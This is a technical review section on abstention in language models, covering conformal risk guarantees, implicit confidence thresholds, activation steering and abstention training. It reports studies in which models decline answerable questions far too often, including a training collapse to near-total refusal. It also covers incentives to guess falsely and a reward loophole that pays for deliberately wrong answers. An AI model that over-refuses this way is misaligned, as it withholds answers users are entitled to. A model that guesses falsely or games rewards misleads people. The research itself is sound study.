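### Bounding selective risk

Guarantees on selective risk are older than conformal abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave one for image classifiers in 2017, using a binary search for the best threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this search may miss a suitable threshold, because selective risk can both rise and fall as the threshold increases.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the exact binomial bound to language models. It chooses the loosest threshold that passes along with every stricter one, which amounts to testing thresholds in a fixed order. Anyone using the method has to add a starting point, because the formula doesn't specify one and, taken literally, would fail at the single most confident answer unless many answers tied for the top score.

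On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers at a target error rate of 15%. Conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares each new answer with the whole calibration set, kept 49%. The target was undemanding, since Dong and Shinnou found that the same model got only 16.8% of CommonsenseQA wrong when it answered every question.

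The 85% also reflects both how many correct answers were kept and how often the error rate stayed within the target. Wang and colleagues averaged scores over 100 random divisions of the data, and gave a division zero if the error rate on its test questions exceeded the target. A method that keeps its error rate just below the target will sometimes exceed it on a finite test set, and score zero for that division. This probably explains an odd result with another model, Vicuna 13B, where the looser Hoeffding bound appeared to keep more correct answers than the exact bound (92% against 79%).

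Dong and Shinnou's method is very similar, but they report coverage and error rates separately. With semantic entropy as the score and a target of 5%, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of TriviaQA questions and got 4.0% of those wrong, compared with 8.8% when it answered every question. When they used the Hoeffding bound instead of the exact one, no threshold passed in any of the 100 random splits of the data.

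The paper's proof doesn't cover its printed algorithm. The proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, while the algorithm uses the full δ. The paper justifies this as testing in a fixed order, but that requires stopping at the first failure, and the algorithm continues through all the thresholds. Most of the measured error rates were still below their targets, which is reassuring about these datasets but doesn't replace the guarantee.

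The results also show a limit of any such guarantee. It limits how often calibration ends with an unsafe threshold, but attempts in which no threshold passes count as successes. With Vicuna 7B on TriviaQA, a threshold passed in only one of the 100 divisions, and 5.7% of the answers it released were wrong. One failure in 100 attempts is well within a failure probability of 5%, but an operator who obtained a threshold for this model would have obtained an unsafe one.

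Xu and colleagues reverse the order of choices. The operator fixes the coverage, and the method then gives a lower bound on the share of given answers that are right. Suppose the operator wants to answer half of all questions and has 1,000 calibration questions, of which the model gets 600 right. The method sets the threshold so that 501 calibration answers pass. If 450 of these are right, then at least 450/601, or 74.9%, of right answers should pass in future. By Bayes' rule, the bound on accuracy is

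0.749 × 0.600/0.501 = 89.7%.

This is almost the same as the observed accuracy of 450/501, or 89.8%. The bound leaves so little room for sampling error because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions (60%) as its true accuracy. For the same counts, the exact binomial method would give a lower bound of only about 87% with 95% confidence. Xu and colleagues' result is better understood as a statement about averages.

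Xu and colleagues also propose a new confidence score. Language models store much of their factual knowledge in components called MLP blocks, one in each layer. The score is based on how strongly, and in what direction, these blocks change the model's internal representation as it produces each word. The researchers expected larger changes when the model draws on relevant knowledge, and right answers did tend to show larger changes than wrong ones.

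With this score, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right across six datasets, more than with any rival. With Gemma 3 4B, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. It beat the best rival by a wide margin on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (0.86 against 0.70), but only barely on CommonsenseQA (0.72 against 0.71). Some of the difference is probably because the new score was trained on graded answers, unlike the rivals in this comparison.

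### What the guarantees assume

All four methods assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions. Formally, the questions must be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if the operator draws both sets at random from the same source. The model, the prompt and the grading method must also stay the same. Lee and colleagues object that real users' questions change over time, and propose continually adjusting the threshold based on whether users approve or disapprove of each answer. How badly the guarantees fail when the questions change has to be measured.

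The binomial calculation also requires the calibration answers to be independent. An operator with few graded questions might have the model answer each one several times to get more data, but answers to the same question are not independent. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* examines a collection with an average of 4.74 answers to each of 492 problems, where errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the roughly 2,330 answers carry about as much information on the error rate as 870 independent ones. A bound that treated them all as independent would be too optimistic.

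Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over questions. A system with a selective risk of 5% might get almost all its geography answers right and half its drug-dose answers wrong, if users seldom asked about drugs. The guarantee also doesn't limit wrong-side decisions, because easy questions can offset hard ones in the average.

### Meeting a guarantee by staying silent

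A system that never answers satisfies any bound on its errors, so critics can object that a guarantee doesn't show whether the system is useful. Several of the results above were valid but useless. Gemini Pro, for example, abstained on every TriviaQA question.

The choice of statistical bound can make a target unreachable, although Dong and Shinnou reply that an unreachable target reflects the limits of the model and its score, not a failure of the calibration procedure. With the same score and questions, Qwen2.5-14B never passed at 5% under the Hoeffding bound but answered 62% of the questions under the exact bound.

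*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* calls a target "model-limited" if the observed error rate exceeds it, and "sample-limited" if the observed rate meets the target but the upper bound does not. Fifty accepted answers without a mistake give an upper bound of 5.8%, so a 5% target is sample-limited, and nine more correct answers would be enough to reach it. If 50 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the same target is model-limited, and more calibration data is very unlikely to help. The operator would need a stricter threshold, a better score or a better model.

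Under the same guarantee, some models can answer far more questions than others. With a target error rate of 10% on CommonsenseQA, Dong and Shinnou's procedure let Qwen2.5-14B answer 87% of the questions and Vicuna 13B only 13%, and both kept their average error rate below the target. Vicuna got 35% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them, about twice Qwen's rate, so any method would have had to withhold more of Vicuna's answers than Qwen's.

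## How abstention errors are distributed around the threshold

A guarantee limits how many wrong answers a system gives, regardless of which questions they come from. Some researchers attribute these errors to borderline questions, others to confident mistakes. They disagree partly because they count different things. Wrong-side decisions, released errors and lost score can be distributed quite differently around the same threshold.

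### Three counts from one model

In the noisy-reading model, a question at distance d from the threshold has a chance Φ(−d/σ) of a wrong-side decision, where σ is the size of the random error in the model's estimate of its own chances. Let f(τ) be the density of questions around the threshold. Adding up the chances on both sides gives the share of all questions on which the model makes a wrong-side decision:

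2 f(τ) ∫ Φ(−d/σ) dd = 2σ f(τ)/√(2π) ≈ 0.8 σ f(τ),

with d running from zero upwards. Each of these decisions loses d points on average, so the score lost per question is

2 f(τ) ∫ d Φ(−d/σ) dd = σ² f(τ)/2.

Both results assume that the density is fairly constant within a few σ of the threshold and that the threshold is not too close to 0 or 1.

If the questions are spread evenly from p = 0 to p = 1, then f(τ) = 1. With σ = 0.1, the model makes wrong-side decisions on 8% of questions and loses 0.005 points per question.

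With τ = 0.70, an ideal abstainer releases 45 errors per 1,000 questions. Noise makes the model answer some questions it should skip, which adds about 14 errors, and skip some it should answer, which removes about 9. The model therefore releases 50 errors in total.

| What is counted | Total per 1,000 questions | Share within 10 points of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-side decisions | 80 | 79% |
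| Released errors | 50 | 55% |
| Lost score | 5 points | 52% |

About 70% of the released errors come from questions that the model was right to answer. Where these errors fall relative to the threshold is weak evidence about noise, because even the ideal abstainer would release 56% of its errors within 10 points of the threshold.

The noisy model scores 40 points on these 1,000 questions, only 5 fewer than the ideal abstainer, because its most frequent wrong-side decisions lose the fewest points. But suppose the model has no chance of answering seven of the questions correctly, yet its confidence on them is 0.95. Answering all seven loses 4.9 points, about as much as the 80 wrong-side decisions combined.

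Mistakes near the threshold are common but individually do little harm if the confidence score's errors are small and not consistently too high or too low. Doubling the typical size of these errors, σ, roughly doubles the number of decisions that fall on the wrong side of the threshold and quadruples the total harm they do.

### Implicit thresholds in four models

Kumaran and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of how abstention varies with confidence. They asked four models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. In a further test, they altered one model's activations to raise or lower its confidence. In another, they told all four models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

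The table gives the results of the first two tests. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

| Model | Right when answering everything | Abstained | Right among answers given | Implicit threshold | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% | 20 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
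| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% | 18 points |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% | 22 points |

The fourth column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%).

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any of the others.

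The fitted curve shows how far the uncertain region extends. At confidence c, a model with implicit threshold t and policy temperature T abstains with probability

1/(1 + e^((c − t)/T)).

For GPT-4o, the threshold t is 0.77 and T is 0.20. The fit predicts that GPT-4o abstains on 38% of questions when its confidence is ten points above the threshold, and on 24% even when its confidence is 1.00, so it doesn't reliably answer at any confidence level.

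"Near the threshold" then covers much of the scale. If GPT-4o's confidence were spread evenly between 0.25, the level of a blind guess, and 1.00, about 28% of its decisions would go against its own threshold. More than half of those would be more than 10 points from it. They would lower the score by about 0.04 points per question, eight times as much as in the example with σ = 0.1.

The width of this region is more certain than its position. Kumaran and colleagues' coefficients for confidence alone give an implicit threshold of 56%, while their fuller model, which includes the other predictors, gives 77%. The policy temperature is nearly the same in both. The choice of threshold changes whether GPT-4o benefits from answering. With τ = 0.77, its answers lose 0.034 points per question, so it would have scored higher by never answering. With τ = 0.56, they gain 0.057 points per question.

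GPT-4o gained only about five points of accuracy by withholding more than half of its answers, although its confidence score could have been used to choose better which answers to release. The paper's main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for that score, but a supplementary table gives 0.75 for the test questions. Even at 0.75, about 82% of the released answers would have been right if GPT-4o had released only its most confident 43%, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

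The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-4o because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The warning may have made the model reject options it would otherwise have chosen.

### Moving confidence directly

To test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it decided whether to answer. They first chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for confidence.

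They then added or subtracted this direction while Gemma processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without this change, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between the answers and the abstention option, and another quarter came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

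The experiment is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention in Gemma, but much weaker evidence that Gemma abstains on the questions it would get wrong. When Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, and when it answered 93%, 53.7% were right. These figures imply that it got about 51% of the additional questions right, so they were only a little harder for it than the ones it answered at the lower rate.

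### Following a stated threshold

When a threshold is stated, it does not have to be inferred from the model's behaviour. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was 46%. The same was true of Gemma at a threshold of 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. All four were too cautious at this level of confidence, by margins ranging from 4 percentage points for DeepSeek to 34 for GPT-4o.

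The same fits measure separately how far a model's threshold is misplaced and how gradually the model shifts from answering to abstaining. DeepSeek followed the stated number most closely on average, but its shift was the most gradual of the four, with a policy temperature of 39 points. With the stated threshold 20 points below its point of indifference, it would still abstain about 38% of the time. GPT-4o's threshold was badly misplaced, and its shift was also gradual, at 31 points. Gemma had the sharpest shift, at 17 points, but only with a prompt that the researchers had picked from 20 paraphrases because it made the model abstain every time at a stated threshold of 100%.

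### Is the measured confidence the right quantity?

These policy temperatures might reflect the measurement more than the models. If a model applies a perfectly sharp rule to some internal quantity, but researchers can measure that quantity only imperfectly, its decisions will look gradual when plotted against the measurement. Kumaran and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, because their predictors fit GPT-4o's abstentions poorly. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), calibrated confidence alone scored 0.106, and adding stated confidence and the other predictors raised the fit to only 0.215.

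Gemma's activations just before it answered, with no option to abstain in the prompt, could be used to predict which questions it would later decline. The prediction still had an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers removed everything that the two confidence measures could predict, so the activations contained some of the information those measures missed.

The internal rule for abstaining may be close to all-or-nothing. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model first answered a question and later decided whether to release that answer or abstain. In Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, a probe of the activations right after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. The probe's readings formed two separate clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained.

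This makes the objection persuasive about the sharpness of the rule. It does not show that the errors lie near the threshold, because the quantity the rule used had little to do with correctness. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.66, and its direction in the activations was almost exactly orthogonal to the direction for the decision. Gemma 4 abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. At these rates, abstaining raised its accuracy only from 57.8% to 58.6%.

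A model that applies a sharp rule to the wrong quantity makes wrong-side decisions over the whole range of p, its chance of answering correctly. If it abstains on about 15% of questions regardless of p, it answers about 85% of those it is almost certain to get wrong, which unbiased noise could not cause.

### Where noise is a good description

The noisy-reading model does better on simpler tasks. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed language models two patches of visual noise and asked which had the higher contrast. They controlled the difference in contrast, so they knew how strongly each picture favoured the correct answer. They measured confidence by how strongly a language model preferred one answer to the other.

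If a model's reading of the evidence is subject to random noise, it should rarely make mistakes when the evidence is strong. Its confidence in those mistakes should be low, because the noise will usually have pushed the reading only just past the boundary between the two answers. As predicted, when the difference in contrast grew, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model that accepts images, became more confident in its right answers and less confident in its wrong ones.

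The pattern also appeared in a test of memory, in which Qwen had to pick the city with the larger population in each of 50,000 pairs. It got only 61.8% right, but its mistakes became less confident as the difference in population grew. The boundary in these tasks lies between two answers, not between answering and abstaining. Still, if mistakes on easy questions come with low confidence, an abstention threshold can catch them.

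On questions about blurred pictures of several objects, confidence in wrong answers did not fall as the pictures became clearer, and in one of the four tests it rose. The researchers don't count this as evidence against the noise account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and the account makes no firm prediction in that case. The support for the account therefore comes from tasks in which one measurable quantity decides the answer. The confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted, which made up 5% to 16% of their post-trained models' errors, came instead from open factual questions.

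### A misplaced threshold

The contrast task also had an abstention test. Qwen first answered, then was prompted to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct.

Qwen ranked its answers well. A rule that withheld the answers with the weakest preference would have matched Qwen's decisions on 91.6% of trials, and the best cut-off would have raised the accuracy of the released answers by only 0.05 percentage points, from 99.95%. But Qwen's threshold was in the wrong place. With τ = 0.60, it earned 0.05 points per question, while answering every question would have earned 0.32.

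Moving the threshold would recover almost all of the loss of 0.27 points per question, which came neither from noise near the threshold nor from confident mistakes. The size of the loss is not typical, though, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the 60% instruction after finding that the model released nearly everything under milder wording and withheld nearly everything under stricter wording.

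A model's implicit threshold is better understood as specific to a set-up than as a fixed trait, because small changes in the task can shift it considerably. In Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 72% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt urged caution and on 35% when it did not. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 68% when it judged an answer it had already given and on 27% when abstention was one of five options.

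### Newer models

Of the four models with fitted thresholds, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three from late 2024 and 2025. Kumaran's experiment included four later models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B. Across four sets of questions, all four models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The study does not estimate these models' implicit thresholds or sort their abstention errors by distance from those thresholds.

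Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, come closer to measuring that distance. They offered ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a mistake. These rewards imply a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty varied from 0.1 to 100.

The next table covers five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with penalties of 10 or more, which imply thresholds from 0.91 to 0.99. The mean distance in the third column is the paper's average loss divided by its share of wrong-side decisions. In the last two columns, abstaining scores zero and a mistake loses nearly one point.

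| Model | Wrong-side decisions, by stated confidence | Their mean distance from the threshold | Actual score per question | Score if the model had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 14 points | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 21 points | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 81% | 46 points | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 7 points | −0.85 | −0.17 |
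| Qwen3-Next Think | 51% | 5 points | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Either side of the dispute could cite GPT-4.1-mini's results, depending on whether it measured distance from the threshold by stated confidence or by accuracy. The model's wrong-side decisions were an average of 7 points from the threshold by stated confidence, but typically more than 80 points away by accuracy. The measures differ so much because the model was extremely overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 0.91 and its calibration error was 0.84, which implies that only about 7% of its answers were right.

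The last two columns split each model's loss by cause. If an outside program had applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, it would have removed more than half of the loss for nine of the ten models. This part of the loss came from models answering when their stated confidence was below the threshold. The rest came from wrong answers with stated confidence above the threshold, which accounted for nearly half of the loss for Qwen3-Next Think and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the exception among the ten.

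The test was bound to produce few borderline cases because its questions are very hard and its threshold is above 0.90. Most questions lie far below the threshold, so f(τ) is small and noise near the threshold can cause few errors. Easier questions with a threshold of 0.70 could produce a different distribution of errors. The strongest models of late 2026, none of which were tested, may also follow a stated penalty better.

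### What a decisive count would need

None of these experiments groups abstention errors by how far the stated threshold is from an independent estimate of p. An experiment that did so would have to avoid several ways in which the method itself could create the pattern being measured.

Researchers would need to set the threshold in advance. An implicit threshold is defined as the point at which a model abstains half the time, so its decisions to answer or abstain will look most mixed there, even if the model actually has the most difficulty elsewhere.

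The estimate of p must also be precise. Suppose researchers run a model 20 times on each question to estimate p, its chance of being right. At p = 0.70, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. An ideal abstainer would then seem to make the wrong choice on about 8% of questions, nearly all of them close to the threshold, because the measurement adds the same kind of noise that the researchers are trying to detect. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes about 340 runs per question.

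Stated confidence is a poor substitute for those runs. Kumaran found that GPT-4o's numerical confidence predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.84, but predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of only 0.61. Because the score mostly reflects the model's decisions, sorting those decisions by it makes them look more orderly than they are.

A count would also need to include results from both repeated runs and pooling questions with similar scores, because the two methods can give very different figures for confident mistakes. For each band of distance from the threshold, it would list wrong-side decisions, released errors and lost score, alongside the figures for an ideal abstainer. If errors are borderline, most of the lost score should lie within a few bands of the threshold, and wrong-side decisions should make up less than half of the decisions in every band. A band far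 below the threshold in which the model usually answers would be evidence that errors are not just borderline.

The number of test questions matters most for measuring rare errors that cause large losses. In the example with τ = 0.70, seven confident illusions in 1,000 questions cause as much loss as all the noise. If a test of 1,000 questions found exactly seven, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per thousand, so the loss from confident illusions might be anywhere from less than half to twice the loss from noise.

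## Whether training improves the decision to abstain or only changes how often it is made

A model usually gives fewer wrong answers after abstention training. It may have learned which questions to skip, learned more facts, or just started skipping more questions. The scores researchers usually report don't show which of these happened.

### What the usual scores leave out

Accuracy, hallucination rate and the difference between them don't show which of two models abstains on the right questions. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of matched coverage, a cautious model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bolder one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The bolder model does better on accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), and the cautious one does better on hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly). Subtracting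 hallucination rate from accuracy puts the bolder model ahead again, by 64 points to 4.9.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that each score treats abstentions differently. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it halfway between. A model can therefore raise its score without getting better at choosing when to abstain. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right and 70% wrong, a difference of −40 points. If it withholds half of its answers at random, the difference improves to −20.

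### Splitting selective risk

At a fixed coverage, a system can lower its selective risk only by getting more answers right or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose a starting model gets W of N questions wrong, and after training it answers a share c of them. Training has corrected F of the answers it gives and spoiled B that used to be right. The trained model also abstains on A questions that the starting model got wrong. The number of errors left is

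W − (F − B) − A.

Dividing by cN, the number of answers given, produces the selective risk:

W/(cN) − (F − B)/(cN) − A/(cN).

The first term is the same for any two methods with the same starting model and coverage. The second term measures how much the answers improved. The third depends on the share of abstentions that fell on questions the starting model got wrong, and this share measures how well a method chooses when to abstain.

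The table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with counts per 1,000 questions calculated from the paper's percentages. One column shows results for the model trained with TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers and penalize wrong ones. The other shows results for the model without this training, when the answers with the highest semantic entropy are withheld.

| | TruthRL | Untrained model, semantic entropy |
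|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 727 | 727 |
| Wrong before abstention or training | 398 | 398 |
| Net errors corrected | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers avoided by abstaining | 235 | 237 |
| Errors left | 118 | 161 |
| Selective risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

TruthRL released 43 fewer errors, and all of that advantage came from better answers.

The pattern was similar across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions that the starting model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. The two were within 1.4 points in all nine combinations of model and question set. Abstaining at random would have scored about 55%, because the starting models got that share of questions wrong, so TruthRL does teach models something about when to abstain, but no more than semantic entropy could already detect.

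The comparison depends heavily on the confidence score used. With answer probability instead of semantic entropy, only 59.5% of the abstentions fell on wrong answers, hardly better than chance. With P(True), 74.8% did. Answer probability may have done poorly because the models wrote out their reasoning first, which left little doubt about the words of the final answer. A researcher who compared TruthRL only with answer probability would conclude that training had greatly improved the model's judgement.

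The measure scores a trained model's abstentions against the starting model's answers, so it wrongly counts an abstention as correct when the TruthRL model declines a question it learned to answer during training. The effect is probably small, since training the same models purely for accuracy raised the share of right answers by only 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

### Training for accuracy first

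If the advantage of abstention training comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training followed by external selection should do about as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then withholding its least confident answers. The table gives selective risk averaged over the nine combinations. In each row, every method has the same coverage as the abstention-trained model. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

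| Abstention training | Its own risk | Untrained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning did worse than the untrained model with semantic entropy in all nine combinations. This doesn't prove that it was worse at deciding when to abstain, because Zhang and colleagues split the risk only for TruthRL. The version of R-Tuning they tested also trains the model on correct answers to questions it had got wrong, which may have made its answers less reliable.

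Accuracy training often made the confidence scores of Llama 3.1 8B worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although a probe refitted after training still separated them well. The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the weaker scores, so the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell in 28 of 36 tests.

### Training a separate selector

Training can improve judgement if a separate component does the judging. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each and graded the answers. They trained a copy of the model to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. They compared this learned selector with the original model's calibrated P(True) score on the same answers to the test questions, so any difference between the two came from judgement alone.

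Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage from the original score's 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. At 0.65, it lowered risk from 23.0% to 16.2% while coverage stayed at about 40%. At 0.85, the original score released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9% of them with a risk of 11.3%. The selector's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the original score. Refitting the original score on the selector's training labels did not improve it, which suggests that the selector had learned to use new features of the questions and answers.

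The same study trained Qwen3-14B to abstain by reinforcement learning, in four variants. One variant had an average coverage of 31.0%, almost the same as the selector's, but 25.7% of its answers were wrong. None of the four clearly beat even the original score, which had a 23.0% risk at 40% coverage. Changing the threshold in the prompt also had little effect on the trained models' coverage. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 points in the variant trained to follow it, compared with 2.2 points in a variant whose rewards did not depend on the stated threshold.

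On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector lost 0.012 points per question, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher. The selector's ranking was still much better than the original score's, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. It lost points because Terven and colleagues had calibrated the conversion from ranking to probabilities on TriviaQA, which put the threshold in the wrong place for NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, a system breaks even if 35% of its answers are wrong, but 45.7% of the selector's were.

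### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces misplaced thresholds to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a mistake or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so the threshold that maximizes the score is zero.

The paper compares a model that always admits uncertainty with an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and one in ten guesses is right. The model that admits uncertainty scores 600, while the one that guesses scores 640 but gives 360 false answers. Developers who choose between models by this score will prefer the one that guesses.

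*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalizing mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of 3 points, which sets the threshold at 0.75, the guessing model's score falls to 640 − 1,080 = −440, while the honest model's stays at 600. The paper argues that developers have to change the main tests this way, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

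An example in the paper shows that a model can guess even when there are signs that it doesn't know the answer. Its authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Repeated sampling would have flagged these answers. A penalty for mistakes gives a model a reason to act on such signs, but it would do nothing about a false date the model gives every time.

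### When penalties silence a model

Training with a penalty can also push the threshold too far the other way. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a model may learn to decline nearly everything, including questions it can answer. Their proof requires three conditions:

- The model would lose points on average if it answered every question.
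- The decision to answer depends on a few parameters that all questions share, so that lowering the chance of answering hard questions also lowers it for easy ones.
- Abstaining is one of the actions that the model chooses between during training.

The collapse follows from how this kind of training works. Let P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) be the chance that the model answers, where v is a number inside the model. If answering loses D points on average, the expected score is −DP. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this score, which is −D × P(1 − P). At first, v falls quickly, but P(1 − P) drops from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, so learning nearly stops once the model rarely answers.

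Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull v back up. Che and colleagues show that this pull is also multiplied by P(1 − P), so it weakens just when it is needed.

The same slope determines how fast P declines. When P is small, v falls at a rate of about DP, which makes P fall at a rate of about DP². After training time t, P ≈ 1/(Dt), so the average loss, DP, shrinks like 1/t. A developer who sees the average reward rise steadily towards zero may mistake this for progress, although the model is only answering less often.

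To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median chance that it would try to answer one fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps before it started answering again.

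These experiments made collapse easy because the first word of each reply could only be a signal to answer or to refuse, and the researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training is less prone to collapse. In five of their nine combinations, the starting model got fewer than half of the questions right, so answering everything would have lost points under TruthRL's rewards. The trained models still answered between 20% and 50% of those questions.

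### Rewards that fail to move the threshold

Even without a collapse, changing the reward may not change how often a model abstains. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which imply confidence thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Average coverage was 55.4%, 55.8% and 55.4%, respectively. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38.2% with the lowest abstention reward to 45.5% with the highest, when it should have fallen.

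A model that followed a threshold of 0.75 would get at least 75% of its answers right, but with the reward of +0.5 the models fell short of that in six of the nine combinations. If few questions have a chance of success between 0.25 and 0.75, moving the threshold within that range should make little difference, but this would not explain the shortfall.

Che and colleagues identify a flaw in the common training algorithm GRPO that may contribute. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a group of G replies contains one answer with a reward of R and G − 1 abstentions with a reward of zero. The average is R/G and the standard deviation is |R|√(G − 1)/G. After the division, the answer's reward is √(G − 1) if R is positive and −√(G − 1) if R is negative, regardless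 of the size of R.

When a model seldom answers a question, a penalty of 9 points therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold is 0.50 whatever the developer intended. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with GRPO in groups of five, so the same cancellation would apply whenever four of the five replies were abstentions.

Higher rewards for abstaining did lead to more abstention in Wei and colleagues' CRAG results, described earlier. Their model also received web pages, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave their models no documents.

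Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns one reward for being right and another of 1 − (Y − c)² for the reported confidence, where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The operator applies a threshold to the reported confidence afterwards.

The separate reward for right answers is necessary because a model could otherwise score higher by being wrong on purpose. A calibrated model with a 30% chance of being right scores an average of 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 for its reported confidence, but it would score 1 if it gave a deliberately false answer and reported zero confidence. Adding 2 points for each right answer raises the average for trying to answer correctly to 1.39 and leaves the score for the false answer at 1.

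With this method, the coverage of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a probe to read the model's confidence from its activations, so they haven't shown that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### Stating the rewards in the prompt

Operators can also try to move the threshold without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence in each answer. The prompt listed rewards of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, which imply a confidence threshold of 0.70 for answering. It also included five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

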